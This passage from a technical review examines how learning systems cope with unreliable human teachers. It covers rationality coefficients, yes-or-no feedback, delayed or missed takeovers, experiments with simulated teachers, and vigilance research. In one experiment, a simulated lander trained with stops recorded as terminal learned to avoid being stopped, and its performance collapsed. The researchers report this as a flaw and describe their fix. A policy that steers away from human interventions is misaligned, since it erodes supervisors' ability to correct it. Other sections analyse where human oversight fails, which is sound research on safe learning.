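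Many systems set the coefficient to 1. This does little harm if the answers all come from one source and are equally reliable, and if the learned values can take any scale, because doubling every value doesn't change the best policy. The coefficient matters more when a system combines several teachers or kinds of feedback, or when the scale of the values is fixed in advance.

Calibration avoids this problem by fixing the values first. The experimenter gives the person a known goal, such as a set number of points for each green square and a set penalty for each red one, and asks them to answer according to that goal. The gaps are then known, and the program picks the coefficient that makes the person's answers most probable. If someone gets 88% of comparisons right at a known gap of 2, the coefficient is ln(0.88 / 0.12) / 2, or about 1.

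In simulations on small grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues fitted the coefficient using four known goals and five answers for each. The fitted value worked almost as well as the true one, and much better than the default of 1 when the simulated person made many mistakes.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating a teacher's reliability does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the supervisor mistakenly picks the path that is worse by 2. If the program assumes a coefficient of 1, this mistake has a probability of 12% under the true values, so a few later answers can outweigh it. If the program assumes a coefficient of 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, and the program will abandon the true values for almost any others that fit the answer. Assuming too low a coefficient never leads the program to rule out the true values in this way. Ghosal and colleagues proved that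 if the teacher makes no mistakes, the true values remain among the best-fitting ones whatever coefficient the program assumes.

Underestimating a person's reliability does harm when the system chooses its own questions. Demonstrations give a learner more information than comparisons if the person is reliable at both, but less if the person is unreliable at both. In one simulation where people were very good at comparisons and poor at demonstrations, a program that assumed a coefficient of 1 for both chose worse questions than one that accounted for the difference.

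In a small study, seven people used demonstration controls that were deliberately slippery. Each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five goals, and the program fitted the coefficient on four goals before inferring the fifth. Fitting the coefficient improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the program could choose between demonstrations and comparisons.

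The fit worked less well for systematic errors. It helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or who noticed only the most intense moments, but not with optimists who overrated the chance of good outcomes. Ghosal and colleagues also concede that in practice it may be hard to "incept" a calibration goal into someone's head. A short calibration session also tests people before they tire, so the coefficient it gives is likely to be too high for the third hour of supervision, and overestimates are the harmful kind of error.

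### Choosing whom to ask

Comparing two teachers is easier than measuring either of them. Let P be the rate at which a teacher picks the worse of two items. Under the Boltzmann rule P = 1 / (1 + exp(β × gap)), and solving for the product gives

β × gap = ln(1/P − 1).

A teacher who picks the worse item 10% of the time scores ln 9, or 2.20, and one who picks it 40% of the time scores ln 1.5, or 0.41. If both judged the same pair, the unknown gap in value between the items cancels out when one score is divided by the other, so the first teacher's coefficient is about 5.4 times the second's. Scores from different pairs are not comparable, because either a poor teacher or a hard question could produce a low score.

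Freedman and colleagues tested this with two simulated teachers whose coefficients were 0.01 and 1, and rescaled the estimates so that the larger was always 1. They call the estimates accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.061 over 100 simulations, but the square root of that figure, a typical error, is about a quarter of the whole scale. Small samples also make such estimates imprecise. A teacher with two errors in 20 answers scores 2.20, but would score 2.94 with one error or 1.73 with three.

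They use the coefficients to decide when to ask a question and whom to ask. In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a student and can spend a day asking one of three professors which of two types of paper is more relevant. One professor answers at random, one is barely better than random, and one is almost never wrong.

A professor who sometimes makes mistakes can be more useful than one who never does. Suppose benchmark papers are worth 5 to the student and theory papers 1. If application papers are worth 8, the best conference is one where they make up 80% of the programme and theory papers the rest. If they are worth 6, a conference with mostly benchmark papers is slightly better. A flawless professor ranks the three types in the same order in both cases, so the ranking doesn't show which conference is better. A fallible professor confuses applications and benchmarks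 more often when their values differ by 1 than when they differ by 3, so the program can estimate the difference from the error rate if it knows the professor's coefficient.

Over 20 such problems, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, the program earned more when it could choose the professor than when professors were assigned at random. With random assignment, it usually failed to find the best conference. However, the professors were simulated and followed the Boltzmann rule exactly, and the program knew their coefficients, which never changed.

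Systems that learn from human preferences usually do not distinguish between teachers. Freedman and colleagues cite three well-known language-model projects that treated all feedback as coming from one person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

### Yes-or-no feedback

A teacher can also watch the policy act and say "right" or "wrong". The usual model for this feedback is Advise, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013. Its consistency parameter, C, is the probability that a piece of feedback is correct. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), C is 0.5 for a teacher whose feedback is random and 1 for one who is always right.

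For each action in each state, the program subtracts the number of "wrong" votes from the number of "right" votes. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong before any feedback, a net count of Δ gives

P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

For a teacher with a consistency C of 0.8 and two net approvals, the probability is 0.64 / 0.68, or 0.94. For a teacher with a consistency of 0.6 and the same count, it is 0.36 / 0.52, or 0.69. Each net approval multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C), which is 4 for the first teacher and 1.5 for the second, so it takes seven net approvals from the second to match two from the first. The program then multiplies these probabilities by those of a policy it is learning from ordinary rewards, so feedback guides the choice of action without replacing the reward.

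The consistency parameter is cruder than the Boltzmann rule because it treats people as equally likely to notice subtle and obvious errors, but it has remained in use. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that Advise beat other methods on simulated feedback in 2013 and that a 2015 study validated it with human trainers. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on it.

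Advise needs to know C in advance. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate it during training instead. The difficulty is circular, since grading the trainer requires knowing which actions were right, and the trainer's feedback is part of the evidence for that. Their program starts from C = 0.5 and alternates between two steps:

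1. Use the current C, the votes and the policy learned from rewards to work out the probability that each action is right.
2. Set C to the share of votes that would be correct, given those probabilities.

For example, if an action has eight approvals, two disapprovals and a 90% chance of being right, the new estimate is (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) / 10 = 0.74. The program repeats the steps and then averages over the states it visits.

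They tested this on a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, whose true consistency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. All eight estimates converged on the true values. The program learned faster than both one without feedback and one that assumed every trainer had a consistency of 0.8. A trainer with a consistency of 0.2 was as useful as one with 0.8, because once the program has estimated that a trainer is usually wrong, it can treat that trainer's answers as evidence for the opposite.

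The game's rewards made this possible. Votes alone are equally consistent with a good trainer and a contrary one who approves all the wrong actions, and the learner can tell them apart only by the game's score. The score serves the same purpose as the known goal in calibration, but a robot that learns purely by imitation doesn't have one.

### Teachers who may say "I don't know"

Both models so far assume that the teacher answers. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, let the teacher decline to answer. In the simplest version, a program looks for a boundary on a line, such as the sideways error at which the arm's plug starts to miss the socket. The program names an error, such as 7 millimetres, and the teacher says "fits", "misses" or "I don't know".

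The program keeps an interval that should contain the boundary and repeatedly asks the teacher about three points, at a quarter, half and three quarters of its length. Either of two results lets it discard the first quarter. If the teacher answers "fits" clearly more often than "misses" at the first point, the boundary lies to the right of that point. If the teacher says "I don't know" clearly more often at the midpoint than at the first point, the boundary must lie closer to the midpoint. The program doesn't need to know in advance how often the teacher errs or declines to answer.

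The value of this clue depends on how doubt changes with distance from the boundary. Let d be that distance. Suppose that the chance of getting any answer shrinks towards the boundary like dᵃ, and that the answers approach coin flips there like dᵇ. To locate the boundary to within ε, the program needs about

- ε^(−a−2b) questions in general
- ε^(−a) questions if "I don't know" becomes steadily more frequent all the way to the boundary

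If a and b are both one half and the target is 1% of the line, these come to 1,000 and 10 questions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the second case, the accuracy of the answers no longer matters, because the program can find the boundary from the abstentions alone.

The gain disappears if the teacher declines equally often at all points near the boundary. In an example from Yan and colleagues, the teacher declines 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, and the boundary lies somewhere in that range. The program then can't tell the three points apart by how often the teacher declines, so it has to rely on answers that are close to coin flips.

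They also compared declining to answer with guessing. One teacher says "I don't know" with a probability that rises to 1 at the boundary, and the other answers at random with the same probability. If the program needs about 100 questions to learn from the first teacher, it needs about 10,000 to learn from the second, because a random answer, unlike an abstention, can mislead it.

A distracted teacher also leaves questions unanswered, but for reasons unrelated to the boundary. If distraction were the only cause, the rate of missing answers would be the same everywhere and would not help locate the boundary. If the teacher also has real doubts, the effect of distraction depends on when it occurs. Suppose distraction makes the teacher miss 40% of all questions, easy and hard alike. The share of questions answered then falls by the same factor everywhere, so the condition for the faster search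 still holds, and the bound on the number of questions rises only by a factor of 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

Distraction is worse when it happens mostly on easy questions. Missing answers would then be concentrated far from the boundary, and a program that treated them as doubt could discard the part of the line that contains the boundary. An "I don't know" button avoids this, since the program can count presses as doubt and ignore questions that time out. The supervisor of a running policy usually has no such button, so the program can't distinguish doubt from other causes of silence.

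### When the model of the person is wrong

Every method so far relies on a model of the teacher that is at best roughly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much an error in the model distorts what a program infers about the person's goals. It measures the model's error by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are identical.

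Hong and colleagues' first theorem applies to any problem with continuous actions, any model of the person and any set of demonstrations. It shows that some possible demonstrator differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet the inferred reward is badly wrong for that demonstrator, with a squared error in its parameters of more than half the largest possible value. The proof constructs a demonstrator with odd preferences for exactly the recorded actions, such as steering at 10.0 degrees but hardly ever at 10.1. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

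Their second theorem assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to reward. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. The exact condition, called strong log-concavity, comes with a constant c that is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

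(2 / c) × the average KL divergence between the person and the model.

Better models of people therefore guarantee a tighter limit on the error, but the limit may still be too loose to use. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence using the discount factors of the person and the model. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.99, the bound is 720.

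Inattention can also violate the concavity condition. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log-probability of an answer keeps falling as the reward counts more heavily against it. If the teacher sometimes guesses, the log-probability instead levels off at a value set by the guessing rate. A curve that flattens out in this way is not concave, so the second theorem no longer applies.

The experiments were more encouraging than the theory. In grid worlds and a lunar-lander game with simulated biases, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Ten people also played the lander game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained one policy on all ten players' data and treated it as the true model of human behavior. As they blended more of this policy into the assumed model, the error in the inferred reward fell.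 But a pooled policy that depends only on the current state of the game averages out any lapses in an individual player's attention, so the experiment did not test changes in attention.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming the Boltzmann rule does more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look enough steps ahead to consider a better one farther away. A program that assumes the Boltzmann rule infers that the distant reward cannot be much better.

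### What theorems ask of a mentor

Some errors cannot be undone, so a system cannot safely learn to avoid them by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of a choice between two unfamiliar actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner has no way to tell which is which, so it has to ask someone, known in this literature as a mentor or advisor.

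The earlier *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) deals only with avoiding catastrophe. The learner mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks the mentor when its situation is too different from any in which the mentor has already shown the action the learner is about to take. This works only if similar situations call for similar actions.

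Even then, in some problems, a learner that asks in an ever smaller share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, although the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn, the gap between the mentor's and the learner's chances of avoiding catastrophe shrinks to zero, and so does the share of steps in which the learner asks.

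The second of these can take a very long time. The bound on the number of questions over T steps grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound for a million steps is 100,000 questions with one feature and about 720,000 with ten.

The theorem requires the mentor to answer every question before the learner acts, and always from the same fixed policy. The mentor may be imperfect, but the theorem guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the mentor. A mentor who avoids disaster 99.9% of the time at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, and a learner with the same chance would satisfy the theorem. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore want high-stakes systems to have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better not to build the system if there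 is no such mentor.

The 2025 paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with irreversible errors. It still assumes a mentor who answers whenever asked, and the learner's performance still approaches the mentor's rather than the best possible.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) lets the learner hand an action over to an advisor, and the learner can end up performing better than the advisor. An earlier post on the same approach, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, requires that the advisor never take a catastrophic action and have at least some chance of taking a nearly optimal one. A previous version required the best action to be the advisor's most likely choice. The weaker requirement is enough because the learner can observe the rewards and needs the advisor mainly to show which actions are safe.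 The trade-off is that the proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses about the world.

A clumsy advisor can satisfy these conditions, but an inattentive one may fail to, because a single careless action at the wrong moment violates the first condition. The post also covers a "locally sane" advisor, who may become unreliable in certain corrupted states, and calls even this requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world".

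### Errors that come in runs

Inattention does not behave like a constant rate of random error, so lowering the rationality coefficient or consistency parameter is not enough to account for it.

First, guessing through inattention affects easy questions as much as hard ones, as lapses during supervision do. Suppose a skilled teacher with a coefficient of 2 guesses on a fifth of all questions, while a less skilled teacher with a coefficient of 1.2 always pays attention. On a pair with a gap of 1, the skilled teacher errs 20% of the time and the attentive one 23%. On an easier pair with a gap of 3, they err 10% and 3% of the time. The formula ln(1/P − 1) would therefore rank the skilled teacher higher after the first pair and lower after the second. Adjusting the coefficient cannot fix this. Freedman and colleagues cite a proof that no single Boltzmann model can represent a mixture of several,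 and the answers of a teacher whose attention comes and goes follow such a mixture.

Distraction also persists from one answer to the next, but Yamagata and colleagues give each simulated trainer one consistency value and draw every piece of feedback independently. A trainer who is 95% accurate when attentive, guesses when distracted and is attentive two thirds of the time has an average consistency of 0.8. If this trainer approves an action four times in quick succession, Advise calculates a 0.4% chance that the action is wrong. But all four approvals probably came from the same state of mind, and if the trainer was distracted, they carry no information. If they did all come from the same state, the correct figure is 3.6%, nine times as high. Repeating a question therefore gives less protection against error than the formula suggests, unless the program waits long enough for the trainer's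 attention to change.

A distracted person often gives no answer. In the Pac-Man experiment, each trainer gave feedback only 20% of the time, but the gaps were random, so every part of the game eventually received some feedback. A real trainer who looks away for a minute gives no feedback on anything the policy does in that minute. A missing answer is an immediate problem for a robot that asks a mentor for help, because the theorems assume that the answer arrives before the next action.

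## Experiments with simulated teachers who are late, silent or wrong

A human supervisor can't miss exactly four errors in ten on request, so researchers who want to know how such lapses affect a learner usually write a program to simulate the teacher. The program responds to the policy's actions by a fixed rule, and the researchers choose the size of each fault.

In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) give other reasons for using simulated teachers. Trials with people are slow and expensive, and people change from one trial to the next. Someone who has taught one system knows the task better when they teach the second, or is bored with it, while a program starts afresh every time.

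Bignold and colleagues give an example using Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. Their simulated teacher approves of any action that pushes the car the way it is already moving. They varied how often the teacher responded and how often it was right, each from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. They ran each of the 36 resulting teachers 100 times. The same experiment with people would take 3,600 training sessions.

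Accurate feedback greatly sped up learning even when it was rare, with diminishing returns as it became more frequent. Inaccurate feedback quickly did harm. With a teacher who responded at every step, performance dropped most when accuracy fell to 40%. The learner in this test added the feedback directly to the game's own reward, so it could not discount a bad teacher.

A simulated teacher needs a rule for what is right, so researchers can use one to test learners only on tasks that someone already knows how to solve or at least judge.

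### Feedback that arrives late or stops

TAMER is a family of methods from the late 2000s in which a person watches a program act and signals "good" or "bad". The program learns to predict this feedback for each action in each state, then takes the action with the best predicted feedback. But each signal comes some time after the action it refers to, and by then the program has taken other actions.

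TAMER-style methods deal with this by spreading each signal over the recent past. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, start from an assumed distribution of delays, f. If an action lasted from time t₀ to time t₁ and the signal came at time T, its weight for that action is the probability that the delay was between T − t₁ and T − t₀:

w = ∫ f(t) dt, from T − t₁ to T − t₀.

The program then adjusts its prediction H(s, a) to reduce w × (H(s, a) − signal)². Suppose that every delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds is equally likely and the program acts 20 times a second. One press of the "good" button then counts towards about 75 actions, with a weight of 1.3% each. Most of these actions had nothing to do with the approval. Over many presses, though, the program comes to predict more approval for actions that regularly come before it than for those that were there by chance.

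The assumed delays have to cover the real ones. Warnell and colleagues asked people to train a program to play an Atari bowling game for 15 minutes. The program assumed the even spread for nine trainers and, for eight, a bell-like distribution peaking at about 0.3 seconds, which earlier work had suggested. The even spread gave better results, probably because the trainers waited to see how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw. The bell-like distribution puts less than 1% of its weight on delays of more than two seconds, so the throw itself got almost no credit.

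Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, used simulated teachers to vary delay, frequency and departure separately. In their maze, a grid of eight squares by eight, the teacher said "good" when a step brought the program closer to the goal and "bad" otherwise. They gave it three faults:

- **Silence.** At each step the teacher responded only with a certain probability, which they set high in some tests and low in others.
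- **Delay.** 30% of responses came at once, 60% came one step late and 10% two steps late. The TAMER-style learners assumed that all three delays were equally likely.
- **Departure.** In some tests the teacher left for good after 30 attempts at the maze.

They compared four learners. The first was a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard program that learns action values from the game's reward alone. The second added the teacher's feedback to that reward. Deep TAMER used only the feedback. Their own method, DQN-TAMER, learned one function from the reward, Q, and another from the feedback, H, and chose the action with the highest

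α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a).

Both weights start at 1, and α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step. It falls to 0.37 after 10,000 steps and to less than 0.01 after 50,000, so the teacher guides early exploration and the reward dominates later.

When feedback came without delay, adding it to the reward improved on the plain DQN. With delay, 70% of the responses went to the wrong step, and the advantage disappeared. Less frequent feedback slowed every learner. Deep TAMER did particularly badly, and it stopped improving once the teacher left because it had nothing else to learn from. DQN-TAMER performed best under all three faults, both in the maze and in a harder game where a taxi has to collect and deliver a passenger. The results are averages over 30 runs, which matters because such programs can do well or badly depending on the random numbers they start with.

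The delay distribution that DQN-TAMER assumed had the wrong shape, but it covered every delay that occurred. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a teacher responded later than the distribution allowed, which was the problem with the narrower distribution in the bowling game. DQN-TAMER also kept learning after the teacher left only because the game still gave rewards. A robot that learns only from a person would, like Deep TAMER, get no further feedback once that person left.

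Arakawa and colleagues also built a small demonstration in which a robot car learned its way through a real maze from a person's facial expressions. A smile counted as "good" and an angry or sad face as "bad". The software misread about 15% of the expressions, reversing the feedback, but the car still learned the route.

### Skipped questions and wrong answers

A teacher who compares two clips of behaviour can decline to answer or pick the wrong clip. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested such faults one at a time on simulated walking robots and robot arms. Their perfect teacher always preferred the clip with more reward. One faulty version skipped some questions, another called clips with similar reward equal, and a third gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

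Skipping questions did little harm, but wrong answers often led to poor performance. On a four-legged robot, the hardest of the walking tasks, learners even did better with teachers who skipped questions or declared ties than with a perfect teacher.

An inattentive person who guessed on a fifth of all questions would produce the same 10% error rate, since half of the guesses would be wrong. The learners used the Boltzmann rule, which does not allow for guesses on easy questions. This may be why so few errors hurt their learning so much.

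The finding about skipped questions is less reassuring about inattention than it looks, because the simulated teacher withheld only the least useful answers. It skipped a question only if neither clip showed much of the desired behaviour, whereas a person who is looking elsewhere also skips questions whose answers would be useful.

### Missed and false takeovers

The corresponding faults in takeovers are letting a bad action pass and interrupting a good one. Pronovost and colleagues tested both on the simulated lunar lander. Their teacher could only press an emergency stop, which ended the run. Without faults, it pressed the stop whenever the value of the lander's action was more than a fixed margin below that of the best available action.

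Two learners trained with this teacher. RLIF received a penalty of −1 for each stop and had no other goal. The other method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), started from an imperfect policy copied from demonstrations and paid a second penalty for moving away from it. At each step its score was

−(1 if the teacher pressed the stop, otherwise 0) − ω × (divergence from the starting policy),

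where ω is a small number and the divergence is the KL divergence.

Missed stops only weaken the average penalty for bad actions. If the teacher misses nine in ten bad actions, the average shrinks from −1 to −0.1. Good actions still receive no penalty, so the best policy stays the same.

A false stop penalises a good action and ends the run, so the learner doesn't see what would have followed, which on a lander is the approach and touchdown. Because one false stop loses the rest of a run, Pronovost and colleagues measured this fault per run. If the chance of a false stop at each step is p and a successful landing takes T steps, the chance of at least one false stop is 1 − (1 − p)^T.

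The table shows the percentage of successful landings after training. For the two middle columns, the first column gives the chance that the simulated teacher misses each bad step. For the last two, it gives the chance of a false stop in each run.

| Chance of the fault | Missed stops, RLIF | Missed stops, RIFT | False stops, RLIF | False stops, RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66 | 99 | 66 | 99 |
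| 40% | 58 | 99 | 58 | 97 |
| 80% | 31 | 99 | 47 | 92 |
| 90% | 45 | 99 | 67 | 91 |
| 98% | 34 | 98 | 43 | 78 |
| 99% | 20 | 95 | 59 | 61 |

The difference between the faults is larger than it appears. If a landing takes 300 steps, say, a 90% chance of a false stop per run comes from a chance of only 0.8% per step. For RIFT, then, interrupting fewer than one good action in a hundred did more damage than missing nine bad ones in ten. (A false takeover would probably cost less if the teacher flew the lander for a moment and then handed it back, because the run would continue.)

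RLIF's results are uneven because they vary between training runs, with margins of error of around 20 points. At the highest rate of false stops, the two methods' results are too close to tell which is better.

Much of RIFT's robustness comes from the policy it starts from. In another test, Pronovost and colleagues started it from a policy that had learned only from stops and landed almost half the time. RIFT hardly improved this policy, which contained no information about the task beyond what the stops supplied.

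If a program records a stop as the real end of the task, the policy loses all later reward, which acts as a heavy extra penalty. When Pronovost and colleagues recorded stops this way, the lander learned to avoid being stopped even with the explicit penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore had the program value the next state as if the run had continued.

In this test, the simulated teacher's misses were independent from one step to the next, unlike a distracted person's. So even with a miss rate of 90%, the teacher had a 90% chance of stopping a lander within 22 consecutive steps of bad behavior.

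### A stop that comes too late

Pronovost and colleagues also delayed the stop by a fixed number of steps. RLIF's success rate fell from 62% with no delay to 35% with a delay of 20 steps and 1% with 32. RIFT's stayed at 99% or above, even with a delay of 64 steps.

In theory, RLIF should tolerate late takeovers, because its discounting carries 72% of a penalty back over 32 steps. In practice it did not, because the learner could not identify which of the 32 actions deserved the penalty.

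Zhu and colleagues built a method called Learning from Delayed Interventions to address this problem. They assume that the teacher judges the size of the error in each of the policy's actions, adds up these errors over roughly the last 30 steps, and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance, α.

If the policy makes an error of 0.2 at every step, a teacher with a tolerance of 1 takes over at step 6, when the total error reaches 1.2, and a teacher with a tolerance of 3 takes over at step 16, when it reaches 3.2. A single error of 3.5 would make both take over at once. With an error of 0.05 per step, the second teacher would never take over, because old errors drop out of the sum and the total stays below 1.6.

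This describes patience better than distraction. Zhu and colleagues give a distracted teacher a higher tolerance, but under their formula even that teacher reacts instantly to a large enough error, unlike someone looking at a phone.

#### Using the delay as information

The learner can't see the tolerance, so it asks. After a takeover, or after the whole session, the teacher says how far things had gone:

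1. The policy had made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown.
2. It had made a significant mistake that would lead to a crash within ten steps, or had slowed down a lot or missed a clear opportunity.
3. It was about to crash unless somebody acted immediately.
4. It had already crashed, or the teacher took over but could not prevent the crash.

Zhu and colleagues chose four coarse levels because people are poor at giving exact numbers but generally know afterwards how late they were.

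The labels determine which stretches of driving the program can compare. If one stretch ended in a takeover at level 3, its total cost exceeded 3, so it was worse than a stretch the teacher let pass at level 2, whose total cost stayed below 2. The program can't rank a stretch that a lax teacher let pass against one that a strict teacher interrupted, because either could be worse. The method therefore treats silence only as an upper limit on the cost, and the limit is higher when the teacher is slower to act. Expert Intervention Learning, by contrast, treats silence as approval.

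A neural network learns a cost c(s, a) for each action from these comparisons. If the network's costs add up to C₁ for the interrupted stretch and C₂ for the silent one, the probability it gives to the correct ranking is

P = exp(C₁) / [exp(C₁) + exp(C₂)],

and training reduces −ln P. With totals of 2 and 1, P is 0.73 and the loss 0.31. If the network has them the wrong way round, P is 0.27 and the loss 1.31. No single comparison shows which step in a stretch was to blame. But harmless actions also turn up in silent stretches, so over many comparisons the cost should settle on the harmful ones.

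Rankings give little information about the scale of the costs, so a second loss sets the scale. The program takes an action the teacher performed, adds random noise to it, and trains the network to give the altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. This assumes that the teacher's actions are optimal and have zero cost.

Finally, the policy π trains on both kinds of evidence:

loss = c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖².

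The first term applies in every state and pushes the policy away from costly actions. The second applies only where the teacher was in control and pulls the policy towards the teacher's action a*. A further term keeps the network's parameters small. In the sliding robot arm example, the first term can change the policy during the drift, where nobody demonstrated anything. A window of 30 steps would still miss the first ten of the forty commands before the takeover.

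#### Results with drivers and a simulated humanoid

People supervised the study's three driving tasks, which took place on a simulated motorway, roundabout and intersection. On the motorway they took over more than 2,200 times. The table compares the trained policies. A run counts as ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. In the "clip comparisons" method, the experts judged which of two stretches of driving was better, at least as many times as they had taken over.

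| Method | Motorway: distance | Motorway: ended early | Roundabout: ended early | Intersection: ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 130 | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Clip comparisons | 513 | 83% | 32% | 46% |
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 928 | 34% | 24% | 40% |

On the motorway, Expert Intervention Learning ended every run early, even though Zhu and colleagues had widened its window so that it counted a step as good only if it came more than 30 steps before a takeover. They think that delayed takeovers still made its costs too optimistic, and its cars did drive the fastest. Spencer and colleagues had predicted that a badly chosen window would only gradually lower the method's performance to that of HG-DAgger, but on the motorway it performed far worse than HG-DAgger. On the roundabout, however, it ended fewer runs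 early than HG-DAgger, so treating silence as approval isn't equally harmful everywhere.

The experts' delays were partly staged. Before each run, they received a target level of tolerance, which rose as the policy improved, to imitate a supervisor who comes to trust it. Afterwards, they reported the level at which they had actually taken over. Even without instruction, experts sometimes failed to react in time, waited to see whether the car would recover, or took control too late to prevent a crash.

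When Zhu and colleagues replaced the reports with the target levels, which were often wrong, the share of motorway runs that ended early rose from 34% to 58%, and the distance fell from 928 to 706. The method still beat all the others, but it also had the advantage of a set of unsupervised runs in which the program labelled every crash as level 4. Without those runs, 50% of tests ended early. The worst result came from leaving out the loss that fixes the scale of the costs, when 99% ended early.

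None of this isolates the effect of delay, since the people, the policy and the traffic all varied together. To isolate it, Zhu and colleagues used an expert policy as a simulated teacher for a simulated walking humanoid, which is too complicated for a person to control. They penalized each action by its squared distance from the expert's action. They collected three equally large sets of takeover data, with low, average and high delay, and trained HG-DAgger on each. As delay increased, the reward fell from 4,165 to 3,714 to 3,343, and the early-termination score rose from 2.1 to 4.3 to 6.7. The reward was thus about a fifth lower with high delay than with low delay.

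With only 150 takeovers on the humanoid, all at high delay, the paper's own method scored 3,863 and clip comparisons scored 3,739, a small difference given how much the results varied. Expert Intervention Learning scored lowest, at 2,433.

### Taking over too early

A takeover can also come too soon. In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a program took control of a simulated robot at one of six fixed moments and finished the task, which was to open a drawer and handle an object in an unfamiliar position. Every policy then trained on the same number of expert actions. The retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the program took over immediately and 78% of the time when it took over at step 80.

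This fits with the humanoid result because Zhu and colleagues timed the takeover from an error, while Zhao and colleagues timed it from the start of the run. At the start, the robot was still doing things it had already mastered, so an early takeover used up the budget of expert actions on those parts. The best moment to take over seems to be just before the part that the policy can't do, which a person can pick only if they know the policy's weaknesses.

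Zhao and colleagues' simulation assumes that the expert can complete the task from any state in which it takes over. This makes late rescues look easier than they are, because the object may already be on the floor when a person takes over late.

### Simulated faults and human ones

Some researchers base their simulated teachers' faults on data from people. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the results of a human trial with Mountain Car, in which people's judgements of the car's actions were right 48% of the time and available at 27% of steps. For yes-or-no judgements, that accuracy is no better than tossing a coin, and it is not far from the 40% at which learning suffered most in the experiment by Bignold and colleagues.

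The same paper creates a "pessimistic" teacher by halving both figures. But a program that can estimate reliability, like the one in the Pac-Man experiment, would learn more from a teacher who is right only 24% of the time than from the realistic one. The average availability of 27% also does not show whether the trial's participants responded at every fourth step or watched closely for a quarter of the session and then stopped.

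Delay is no simpler to simulate. The trainers in the bowling game deliberately waited for the pins to fall, so the length of the delay depended on the game. A simulated teacher with a fixed delay would have the right average delay, but its delay wouldn't change with the game.

The choice of rule can affect which method looks best. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, the human-gated teacher was a program that took over after a predefined sign of failure. Policies trained on its corrections did worse than policies trained on complete demonstrations in 12 of 15 settings. On a physical robot that plugged in a cable, the human-gated method did better. This reversal does not prove the rule wrong, because the tasks differ.

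Most of these experiments also change one fault at a time. Lee and colleagues do this to separate the effects, but acknowledge that a single fault may not match real behaviour. A tired person may well respond more slowly, stay silent more often and make more mistakes all at once, and testing each fault alone doesn't show their combined effect.

Pronovost and colleagues ran no tests with people because they could not have controlled the takeovers precisely enough. Teegavarapu and colleagues warn, however, that a method tuned to an unrealistic simulated teacher may not work for real users. A simulation can show what happens to a learner if its teacher misses a third of all errors, but researchers have to watch people to find out whether supervisors miss that many, and whether they miss them singly or for a minute at a time.

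## Laboratory experiments on how attention fades

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth took on a commission to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory version of the job, a pointer like a clock hand moved round a plain white background in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Observers watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that detection fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement.

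Mackworth, who published the first results in 1948, also looked for ways to prevent the decline in attention. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes made the decline much smaller.

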